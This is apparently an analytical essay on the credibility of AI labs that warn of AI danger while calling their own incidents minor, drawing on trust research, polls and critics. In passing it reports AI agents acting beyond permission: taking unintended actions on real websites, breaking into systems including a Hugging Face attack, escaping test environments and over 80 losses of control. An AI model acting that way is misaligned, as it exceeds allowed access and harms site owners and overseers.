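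The White House has been less confrontational than the states. On the day of the attorneys general's letter, it confirmed that it would host AI companies the next day to review a framework from President Trump's June 2 executive order, Fox Business reported. After Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to the news agency IANS. In doing so, it treated the problem as real but did not endorse or reject Anthropic's judgment that the impact was minimal. The government was unusually well placed to check that judgment because federal agencies ran some of the websites.

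In one case, officials confirmed the labs' judgment of a danger. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies judged that there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government before making the announcement, and they did not name the affected algorithms.

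Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency had therefore publicly backed both the bad news and the reassurance, which no agency had done for the labs' accounts of their break-ins.

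Officials' actions were also consistent with the announcement. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Such urgency does not require an immediate threat, because replacing encryption takes a long time and attackers can store messages now to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own move to the new standards, to the first half of 2027.

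This discovery was easier to confirm than an account of an incident would be, because specialists can check a mathematical weakness without reading a company's logs or interviewing its staff. The weaknesses were in other people's algorithms, so neither company was judging its own failure or had much reason to play the matter down. But because the details are secret, the public has to trust the agencies as well as the labs. The British agency also learned of the discovery through the US government, so the two governments' views may not be fully independent.

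### Are officials judging credibility or conduct?

Officials are mainly judging the labs' conduct. The 15 attorneys general want OpenAI to stop a type of test, and Bonta's nuisance claim would depend on how OpenAI secured and monitored its models. Also, none of the letter, the subpoena or the two states' lawsuits is directed at Anthropic, although Anthropic publicly withdrew part of its first account of its own incidents. If officials were mainly concerned with how labs judged the severity of their incidents, Anthropic would have been an obvious company to question, but they pursued OpenAI, whose agents had done more.

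When officials judge credibility, they tend to believe the labs' alarming statements and doubt the comforting ones. Marshall and Bonta treat the danger from AI as real. Bonta also accepts OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control while dismissing its blog posts as "self-serving". This is a reasonable way to treat a witness, since people seldom invent facts that damage them. It is also convenient for anyone suing a lab, because both habits help the case. Most state attorneys general are also elected and may gain from a public fight with a large company.

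The labs' warnings have not earned them much goodwill either. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote that organizations had a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" against attackers using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Whether or not he had that letter in mind, Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

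Officials have said little about whether the labs judge their own incidents honestly. Bird addressed the question most directly when she charged that OpenAI had downplayed the breach, but she did so in a press release, where she didn't have to support the charge. The two state lawsuits could test OpenAI's credibility more thoroughly, but they concern its promises about safety, not how it describes incidents afterward. California can win its deception claim without proving that anyone lied, while Florida's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation would require Uthmeier to show that OpenAI knew its statements were false when it made them.

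## What does research on trust say about mixed messages?

A developer that warns about AI in general and calls its own failures minor probably won't lose much trust just for doing both. Psychologists have found that people mainly punish deception, concealment and reassurance that turns out to be wrong, so most of the risk to trust comes from calling the failures minor. But nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of nuclear plants, food additives, consumer brands and fictional acquaintances, and some of it conflicts.

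### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The best-known hypothesis in this field is trust asymmetry, which holds that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. The psychologist Paul Slovic published the classic test in 1993. He and his colleagues gave 103 people 45 short statements about a nuclear power plant, some describing good management, such as careful record-keeping, and others describing bad management, such as poor record-keeping. Participants rated how much each statement would change their trust in the managers. Slovic reported only the most extreme answers, but *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis of all of them. On a scale that ran to 7 in each direction, participants said that bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 on average and good news would raise it by 3.07.

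The individual statements are more useful to a lab than the averages. Trust rose most when people read that a local board had the authority to close the plant. It fell most when they read that staff had falsified records, and nearly as much when they read about a cover-up. A serious accident that staff had brought under control still lowered trust, though less than almost any other negative statement. An accident at a plant in another state, which these managers had nothing to do with, also lowered trust.

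If people judge AI labs the same way, a lab that reports an incident can expect to lose a little trust, however well it contained the incident. OpenAI's breach would also have somewhat reduced trust in Anthropic before Anthropic had found any incidents of its own.

Later researchers wondered whether bad news always affects trust more than good news, or whether Slovic had picked an industry that people already disliked. Eiser and White tested this by describing six good and six bad events, set in either the nuclear industry or the drug industry. Participants viewed the drug industry more favourably. Bad news had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect on trust in the drug industry. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments on food additives, the first with 235 people. Bad news about food colourings outweighed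 good news only among people who already disliked colourings. With vitamins, which most people like, good news tended to count for more.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Participants with firm opinions interpreted events to suit those opinions, but those in the middle still gave bad news more weight than good, consistent with Slovic's pessimism. These undecided people are presumably the ones a lab most hopes to win over.

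Even a real disaster may change fewer minds than one would expect. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

A lab should therefore expect the same pair of statements to divide its audience. People who trust Anthropic will tend to accept a mild severity judgment as information, while those who distrust the company will tend to hear an excuse. Neither reaction is strong evidence of whether the judgment was right.

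The effect on trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a standing policy. When Eiser and White sorted Slovic's statements this way, good policies raised trust more than good events did (3.64 against 2.50), but bad events lowered it more than bad policies did (5.10 against 4.35). In a second study, with 36 people, good policies again had more effect than good events, about twice as much, while bad policies and bad events had similar effects.

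An AI incident is a bad event, the kind of news that damaged trust most in the first study. Labs often respond with a good event, such as a newer model that stopped by itself, but good events had the weakest effect on trust. OpenAI's new rule about pausing after severe alerts is a policy, so it should do more for trust than a good event would, if people believe the company will follow it.

### What makes people trust a source on risk?

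Companies that talk about danger can gain trust because people don't expect it of them. Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) tested six hypotheses against survey data about industry, government and citizens' groups in *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*. They found that trust depends on whether people see a source as knowledgeable and expert, open and honest, and concerned and caring. They also concluded that organizations gain the most trust by defying a negative stereotype. For industry this meant showing concern, since people tend to assume that a company has expertise but doubt that it cares about anyone else.

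A general warning fits this description well, because few people expect a company to announce that its product could cause a catastrophe. They do expect a company to judge its own incidents as mild. A lab that does both defies the stereotype with its warning and confirms it with its severity judgment. The survey looked at each perception separately, so it doesn't show which would affect trust more. It also doesn't show whether these perceptions lead to trust or result from it. Eiser and White point out that people may credit a company with honesty and concern because they already trust it.

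A warning could also raise one kind of trust while lowering another. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the AI industry with three questions: how much people trust AI companies in general, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. An executive who warns about losing control might persuade people that AI's creators put safety first but can't control what they build. The researchers averaged the three answers, which is reasonable for an overall measure but would hide this effect.

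*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2023) treats the two kinds of trust as separate factors in how people use advice about risk. A lab wants people to believe both that it is sincere about the danger and that it can manage it, but the more frightening its warning, the harder it is to believe that the lab can manage the danger.

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* and also found that trust had several parts, which they call instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded. Overall trust was higher among people who knew more about AI and used it more often. But the survey measured trust in the technology, and a person can rely on a chatbot every day and still doubt its maker's report of a break-in.

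A company benefits from defying a stereotype only if people believe that its warning runs against its interests. They may not, because warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten civilization also implies to customers and investors that the company's product is very powerful. *Tainted altruism*, a replication with 501 participants, confirmed an earlier finding that people approve less of someone with both altruistic and commercial motives than of someone with purely selfish ones. So if people take the warning as a sales pitch, they could judge a lab that claims to be protecting humanity while selling subscriptions more harshly than a lab that only sells subscriptions.

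These two findings lead to opposite predictions about the same warning. One way to reconcile them is to suppose that people's reaction depends on whether the company gives something up. If it gives up nothing, the warning can be read either way, but it is hard to see how shelving a finished model, as OpenAI did in September, helps a company sell anything.

### When does inconsistency look like hypocrisy?

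People dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived, according to Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale, who published five online studies in 2017. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarizes them. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a runner on a team with a doping problem and a student whose classmates might be cheating. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the bad behaviour, but only if they had no information about the character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to do it.

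A lab therefore has more to gain from criticizing reckless AI development than from announcing that it is careful, but also more to lose if it then acts recklessly. In the third study, participants judged hypocrites, who condemned something and then did it, more harshly than people who lied about doing it. On a sliding scale where higher was better, hypocrites averaged 32, liars 36, and people who did the same thing without comment 45.

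A later replication with 338 people produced scores of 35, 36 and 47. Participants again penalized both hypocrisy and lying, but the difference between the two shrank to 1.5 points and could have been chance. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of the original size. The safest conclusion is that hypocrisy is about as damaging as lying.

The fourth study is the most encouraging for labs. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same things and said nothing. But in the fifth study, participants did not forgive the hypocrisy of people who confessed only to an unrelated but equally serious fault.

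Most general warnings are predictions, so a lab isn't hypocritical just because it warns of dangerous AI and then has an incident. The comparison to hypocrisy starts to fit when a lab uses its warnings to present itself as more responsible than its rivals. The lab is then sending a moral signal, and an incident can show that the signal was false.

If so, the lab has to admit to the fault it warned about. If a lab has warned about models acting against people's wishes and then reports that somebody misconfigured a network, it is admitting to a different fault, even if the report is true. In its September revision, Anthropic acknowledged recklessness in its models, which is closer to the kind of confession that participants forgave.

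A general admission of imperfection may not help. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, were judged more harshly than hypocrites who claimed never to lie. Unlike the honest hypocrites in Jordan's study, who condemned the behaviour while admitting to it, these people excused it in advance. A lab could therefore be judged more harshly for saying, realistically, that some escapes from test environments are inevitable than for promising perfect containment and later breaking that promise. This gives labs an unfortunate incentive to overpromise, though nobody in these studies was hurt by a broken promise, and people might be less lenient if they had been.

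A reputation for skill can make people react more harshly to hypocrisy. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that perceived competence influences how much outrage hypocrisy causes, and that people treat competent hypocrites as calculating. This applied even when the person's competence was unrelated to the misdeed. AI labs advertise their competence, so few people will excuse their mixed messages as confusion.

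All of this concerns individuals, but people also call companies hypocrites. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied what happens when a company's statements about social responsibility conflict with reports of what it did. Participants saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came after. They also tested an "inoculation" strategy, in which a company exposes its audience to a mild form of the criticism in advance. This reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the statement or the conduct came first.

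AI labs have mostly made statements before their incidents, which is the worse order if people take those statements as promises. Their assurances about secure sandboxes and careful monitoring, which California now uses against OpenAI, closely resemble the company pledges that Wagner and his colleagues tested. Their warnings that AI systems may escape control are more like an inoculation, since they prepare people for bad news. The study would therefore give a lab that issued only warnings little reason to worry.

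Wagner, Korschun and Troebs (2020), in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, divide corporate hypocrisy into behavioural, moral and attributional facets, which distinguishes a mismatch between words and conduct from an attempt to deceive. Across six studies, *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* makes a related distinction between news that a company's results don't match its claims and news that it had an ulterior motive.

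Labs are challenged on both their results and their motives. Outside investigators, for example, reported hundreds of agents where OpenAI had mentioned only "the models". A lab can resolve that kind of conflict over results by publishing more data, but more data won't settle the accusation that its warnings are marketing, because a company with a bad motive could publish accurate data too.

Lee and Hur (2024) found in *How does corporate hypocrisy undermine corporate reputation?* that perceived hypocrisy damages a company's reputation by reducing customers' trust and emotional attachment. The damage was smaller when customers thought highly of the company's social responsibility. A company's existing reputation shapes how people take bad news about it, as is also the case with nuclear power and food additives.

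### Does it help to report one's own failures first?

Lawyers and public relations people call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own bad news before anybody else can. In mock trials in 1993, Williams and colleagues found that jurors considered a defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict, if the defence brought up damaging evidence before the prosecution did. Researchers in marketing and crisis management have since found similar benefits for organizations.

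Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, asked what a confession should contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some participants learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself. In some versions he also explained why he was confessing, or described his team's extensive investigation that found the donation. He returned the money in every version, so that could not explain differences in how participants judged him.

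In a combined analysis of this experiment and five others, both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible but no more expert. This finding is useful to an AI lab in the first week after an incident, when it knows how it found out but not yet exactly what its model did. Anthropic's July account gave readers a good deal of information about how it found out, including dates and the number of runs searched.

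The researchers warn that such details help only if they are flattering. People may think less of someone who confesses because a subordinate was about to expose them, or who found the fault by luck. Anthropic had to report that it began searching after a rival's disclosure. In July, OpenAI claimed to have discovered the activity internally, which is the kind of detail that raises trust, but its August report undercut that claim. None of the six experiments tested what happens when someone's account of how they found a fault later needs correcting.

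The benefit depends on the audience's awareness of persuasion and the company's reputation. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, but had no effect when they were. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for companies with poor reputations but made no difference for those with good ones.

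Together, these two results mean that the labs people distrust have the most to gain from disclosing their own failures, but they also face the most suspicion about their motives, and that suspicion removes the gain. A dull technical report may therefore be better for a lab than a polished announcement with a statement from the chief executive.

The type of crisis probably matters as well, as Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink argue in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*. Culture may matter too. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the strategy may not be equally powerful everywhere. Six pairs are too few to establish how its effect differs, but the possibility is relevant to labs because they publish one report for the whole world and most of the experiments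 had Western participants.

Lawyers may also influence what labs disclose. *How to tell the crisis* describes a long-standing tension between legal counsel and crisis teams, because marketing specialists recommend quick and full disclosure while organizations fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson says. The California lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's own figure for losses of control, which gives labs' lawyers another reason to be cautious.

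A more basic problem is that these experiments compare companies that confess with companies that someone else exposes. Companies can often keep an incident secret instead, as Anthropic could in July, at least for a while. The experiments don't show that confessing preserves more trust than keeping the secret would.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. Those that acknowledge risks get little credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosure isn't yet normal. The study covers ordinary disclosures of risk, not reports of break-ins, but it implies that the first companies to disclose fare worse than they would if every company disclosed. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

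### What happens when a reassurance turns out to be wrong?

When a lab judges how severe its own incident was, investigators may later find evidence that contradicts it. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) studied a similar risk by showing people a filmed job interview with an accountant who had been in trouble over an incorrect tax return. The accountant either apologized or denied responsibility. Denial restored trust better if later evidence pointed to innocence, and apology did if it pointed to guilt. Apology also worked better when the accountant was accused of incompetence, and denial when the accusation was dishonesty.

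A developer that calls an incident minor takes a risk similar to denying it. It gains if no more harm emerges and loses if more does. It also takes this risk when it knows least about the incident, as Anthropic did in July.

The distinction between competence and dishonesty is harder to apply. A badly sealed test environment is plainly a fault of competence, so the lab should admit it. Misalignment looks more like a fault of character, but the character is the model's, so it isn't obvious whether people would blame the company for poor engineering or for something worse.

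Public relations scholars have a broader theory about such choices, situational crisis communication theory, which advises a company to match its response to how much people blame it. A company that had little control over an accident can minimize it or offer excuses, but one that could have prevented the crisis should apologize and offer compensation. Most AI test incidents belong in the second group, since the developers designed the tests and chose the safeguards.

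Choosing the right response may matter less than the theory implies. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Ma and Zhan found that how much people blamed an organization was strongly related to its reputation, while using the recommended response had only a weak benefit. *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, a comment published alongside it, acknowledges that the theory has limits and says that help in finding them is welcome. If blame causes most of the damage to reputation, a lab gains more by preventing the next incident than by wording its report well.

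Eiser and White's work on errors is the most direct guide to severity judgments. They borrowed a scheme from experiments on perception, in which an observer has to decide whether a faint signal is present. Anyone who judges a danger can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Applied to AI incidents, the scheme looks like this:

| | The incident was serious | The incident was minor |
|---|---|---|
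| The lab calls it serious | Hit | False alarm |
| The lab calls it minor | Miss | All clear |

In one study, 64 people rated how each outcome at a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers, on a scale from −3 to 3. In the open version, the managers told the public, and in the closed version they didn't. Openness made a large difference, with an average rating of 0.22 when managers were open and −0.80 when they weren't. Participants also gave higher ratings to managers who had treated a situation as dangerous. Whether the managers had been right made no significant difference overall.

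Trust fell sharply only after a concealed miss. It fell much less after an open miss, even though the example was serious. Managers had ignored corrosion in a storage tank, which then leaked a toxic substance, and they admitted that ignoring it had been wrong.

The July judgment that Anthropic withdrew in September was roughly an open miss, because the company announced the mistake itself. For that case, this study predicts a modest loss of trust. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is closer to a concealed miss, although it is debatable whether there was a serious danger to miss. If the study's prediction holds, OpenAI will have lost more trust over the wiki than the wiki's small effects would suggest.

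In a follow-up study, Eiser and White found that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors in general. Similarly, one lab's mistaken reassurance might make another lab's accurate one harder to believe.

How a company treats people after an incident can change how dangerous the incident seems. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993), people read invented news stories about an environmental risk. In two of the three experiments, readers saw greater risk when the story described angry, distrustful public meetings, even though the information about the risk was the same. The Philadelphia police's anger about the false tip could also make that incident seem more dangerous.

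### How many false alarms will people forgive?

A lab could avoid misses by calling every doubtful incident serious, and Eiser and White's results give this some support. An open false alarm, in which managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a faulty sensor system, raised trust more than an open hit did, and even a concealed false alarm didn't lower trust.

But each participant considered a single alarm, and Eiser and White acknowledge that people may not tolerate several in a row. Tornado warnings are a better test, since about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the country with more false alarms, which suggests that people there had stopped paying attention. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states,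 the local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

One of the two studies measured deaths and injuries, while the other used people's own accounts of their behaviour. I would give more weight to the casualty data, because people can sincerely say they would take shelter and then not do it. However, areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that statistics can't fully correct for.

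Most general warnings about AI can't become false alarms, because they have no date. This protects the lab, but also keeps it from getting the credit a forecaster gets for being right. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents is an exception, because people will be able to tell by September 2027 whether it has come true. If it hasn't, they may reasonably disagree about whether he was wrong or the slowdown he called for helped. Hurricane forecasters can't explain a miss this way, because their warnings don't affect the storm.

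False alarms could also reassure people too much, as near misses did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. A lab that keeps reporting "serious" incidents in which nothing terrible happens could lead its audience to believe that serious incidents are harmless.

### How far do these results carry over to AI labs?

Nuclear and chemical plants are the closest comparison to AI labs, because the companies that run them also create a danger for people who never agreed to it. But a plant's neighbours can learn about it from inspectors, measurements and their own experience, while the public knows most AI incidents only through the developer's report. The public therefore has less chance to catch a mistaken reassurance and more reason to care whether the developer is honest, so findings about openness probably apply more strongly to AI labs than to these plants.

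Research on weather warnings applies least well to AI labs. Forecasters don't cause tornadoes or earn more when people fear them, and any patience people have with their mistakes depends partly on that. A company that builds the thing it warns about shouldn't expect the same patience.

Studies of consumer brands lie somewhere in between. The companies have commercial motives, as AI labs do, but their products are familiar and the harm usually becomes clear quickly. Customers can also punish a brand by switching to another. That option is of little use to someone whose data was in a system an AI agent entered during a test, since that person may never have been the lab's customer.

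Most of these researchers also asked people about an invented organization minutes after they had read about it. The public hears about real AI labs over months, through headlines and other people's arguments, and already has opinions about them. The small differences found in the experiments may disappear under those conditions.

Recent experiments on AI messages tend to study warnings that aren't attributed to a particular company. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risk and others about present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This result favors labs accused of using distant dangers to distract from current failures, because people seem able to worry about both. But participants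 weren't judging a company that had caused any of those failures.

No published experiment seems to have shown people both a general warning and a severity judgment from the same AI lab. Researchers could run a simple one by writing an incident report in two versions, one calling the failure minor and one calling it serious, and showing half the readers of each version a warning from the lab's chief executive first. They would need to measure trust in the lab's honesty, motives and competence separately, since a warning may raise one and lower another. To detect an effect as small as the original gap between hypocrites and liars, they would need about 230 people in each group they compared. They could then tell everyone that the incident had been worse than the lab first reported, and measure trust again.

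## How do the public and critics read the labs?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults share the fear in the labs' general warnings but distrust the people who issue them. Critics disagree about why the labs give warnings, and their explanations lead to different predictions about how a lab would describe its own failures.

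### What the pollsters asked

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, since someone who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably be concerned. News reports can also change the impression a poll gives. On September 16, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described a frightened public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

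More Americans view AI negatively than positively, and this doesn't depend on one survey question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found the same result in all of them. They include Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, also found that most adults think AI is moving too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

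| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | AI's effect on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Whether government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI | 68% too little |
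| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | AI's effect on society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Anthropic got a similar answer when it surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*.

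None of these polls, and apparently no other published poll, asked whether a lab's general warnings are consistent with its statements about its own incidents. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from November 13, came fairly close, but asked about the leaders of major AI companies as a group and not about anything they had said.

Many people would struggle to say whether the labs' warnings are consistent with their judgments of their own incidents. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), from May, found that most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. A few said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control. Most people probably know the warnings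 and incident reports only from headlines and have never compared them.

### Did opinion change after the July disclosures?

The best comparison shows almost no change. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%. March's margin of error was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so a rise of more than 3 points is unlikely. The large increase came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March.

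The incidents may still have had an effect, because people can be alarmed by agents breaking into companies yet expect AI to do little harm in their own lives. Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, as happened in the labs' incidents that summer.

Results from other polls are mixed. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI had improved, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October, the month after Amodei's essay on slowing down.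 Annenberg's summer survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, so it will be a useful baseline if the centre surveys the same people again.

Support for regulation was high long before July, though the incidents may have strengthened it. In April 2025, 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Quinnipiac University (2025), and by March 2026 the figure was 74%. In September 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A differently worded 2025 poll, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, had already found that 80% favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

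### Do the warnings sell AI?

The linguist Emily Bender thinks warnings of catastrophe are a way of boasting about a product's power. "It's just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power," she told the BBC, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She adds that such talk distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

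Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) extends the argument from forecasts to incident reports. It discusses a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI's account in the model's system card left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved, which made the model sound more independent than it was. OpenAI published the system card voluntarily, and the article suggests that it did so because frightening stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

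This is a better argument than one about forecasts, because readers can compare OpenAI's account with what people did. But Bender and Quanta made their arguments before July. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, has since published its own evidence of an attack by OpenAI's models. The labs' claims about their models' hacking ability now have outside evidence behind them, although that evidence has little bearing on claims about human extinction.

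The Star quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, as saying that the labs' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before they sell shares. Bender, by contrast, describes the labs as trying to impress people. A company could try to do both, since investors may like hearing that a technology is powerful and voters may like hearing that someone is prepared to restrain it.

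If the labs' warnings are a marketing campaign, it has gone badly with the general public, since only 24% of Americans have even some trust in AI leaders. It may have worked better with people who know the companies. In May, Anthropic, which warns about AI at least as loudly as any rival, ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands, according to Axios (2026). That fits the marketing theory, but Anthropic could also have ranked that high because people liked Claude and ignored the warnings.

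### Do they keep rivals out?

David Sacks argues that Anthropic is frightening people to get regulation, and that its hidden goal is to sideline competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. The theory is economically plausible, since rules tend to burden small companies more. It also explains better than the marketing theory why a company would ask for limits on itself.

However, a lab that frightens politicians in the hope of a rule that only it can afford to follow could end up with one that stops its own work. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI "kill switch". A Quinnipiac poll found that 30% of Americans want companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% want them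 to slow down. According to Axios, the labs feared losing control of the politics altogether.

Sacks's theory also applies unevenly. OpenAI lobbied against California's AI law before asking the state to strengthen it, so at least in 2025 it didn't see regulation as an advantage. Even if a lab wants to burden its rivals, the danger it describes could still be real.

### If the labs believe it, why build it?

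Other critics accept that the labs are sincere but object to their actions. Axios quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who accused the labs of running a "blind race to build a death machine first". The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, provided some of the evidence for this view in its AI Safety Index, which found that leading labs had weakened their promises to pause.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* bases its case on a single fortnight in June 2026. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause, filed confidential papers to sell shares, and released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. The next day Amodei published an essay saying that AI was moving at "lightning pace" and needed binding regulation. Anthropic had also raised the usage limits on its coding tool by 50% for paying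 subscribers, and OpenAI was offering businesses two free months of its own. The article slightly overstates the coincidence by saying that both labs released their most powerful models in that period, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come out in late April. This error doesn't undermine its main argument that a company gives up nothing by calling for international coordination but commits itself to growth when it launches a product or sells shares.

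The labs answer that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. "You want the option to be able to take your foot off the gas," Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June. But Anthropic proposed to suspend frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition that, according to The Star, is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet. An offer on those terms commits the company to little, and it would be more persuasive if the labs also said what they would do if the condition were only partly met.

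The most damaging version of the criticism came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months there and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". His post had 142 million views on X within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same since 2023 to far smaller audiences. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had made people receptive to Coxon's post, and that an "availability cascade" followed, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

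His colleagues' statements are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". No sensible marketing department would want a senior scientist to say that the company has no such plan. These statements are strong evidence that some of the people issuing warnings are sincere, but not proof that the executives or the press office are.

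The labs maintain that their warnings are sincere and their incident reports are accurate. Axios gives a reason to believe the warnings are sincere. The labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and with early training data months ahead, so they are often reacting to progress that nobody else can see. The incident reports could be accurate too, because Hubinger's 10% concerns future systems and is compatible with calling a false police tip minor. But this is true only if the labs grade their incidents fairly, and the same secrecy that would explain their alarm makes the grades hard to check.

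### Is it a general crisis of trust?

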